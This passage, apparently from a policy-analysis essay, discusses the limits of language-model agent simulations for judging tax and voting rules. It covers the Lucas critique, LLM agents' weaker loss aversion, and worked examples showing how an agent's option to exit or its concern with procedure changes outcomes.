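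The agents may also react to a policy differently from people. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model agents mind losses less than people do and care less about the future. A simulated minority would therefore be too calm about losing what it has and would undervalue a promise that its turn will come.

The economist Robert Lucas raised an older form of this worry in 1976. He argued that patterns found under one policy can't safely predict behaviour under another, because people notice the change and revise their plans. This is now called the Lucas critique. Agents that keep learning avoid part of the problem because they respond to new taxes, but only in the way their designer's learning method allows. In the tax economy, the amount agents work is exactly proportional to the share of pay they keep. If real people responded less strongly,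 A's favourite tax would be higher than 0.43 and every score in the audit would change.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that the critique may not apply to small policy changes because the public would take a long time to notice them. That argument might hold for a one-point change in a tax, but it can't hold for a new voting rule, because voters have to know about the rule to use it.

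Koster and colleagues used a better test, in which real people played under the trained rule before voting on it. A similar test of minority protection would put people in the minority's position and compare their scores with the agents' scores. Even then, a model of how people behaved in the past may fail once they know that someone is modelling them. Rawat notes this problem, drawing on the review by Tacchetti and colleagues.

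### Whether the losers would accept the result

A simulated agent can reject a result only in ways that its designer has programmed. In the tax economy, agents can work less, but they can't leave, hide income or organise a protest. Suppose F could leave for another economy that would give it 4.00. F would stay under the phantoms, where it gets 4.14, but would leave under the median, where it gets 3.84, taking the largest income with it. Even if the tax stayed at 20 per cent, the rebate would shrink and A's utility would drop from 0.96 to 0.72. Adding this one realistic action would therefore leave A, the poorest agent, worse off under the median than under the phantoms, where it gets 0.87.

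People also care about how a decision was made. The formula for A's utility gives 0.96 at a tax of 0.20 whether the agents voted for the tax, chose it at random or had it imposed on them. A real person on the losing side might pay the tax if it had been voted for but refuse if it had been imposed, and more runs of the simulation would not reveal this. Finding out requires asking people who have lost, ideally after several rounds under the rule and with a real chance to choose a different one.
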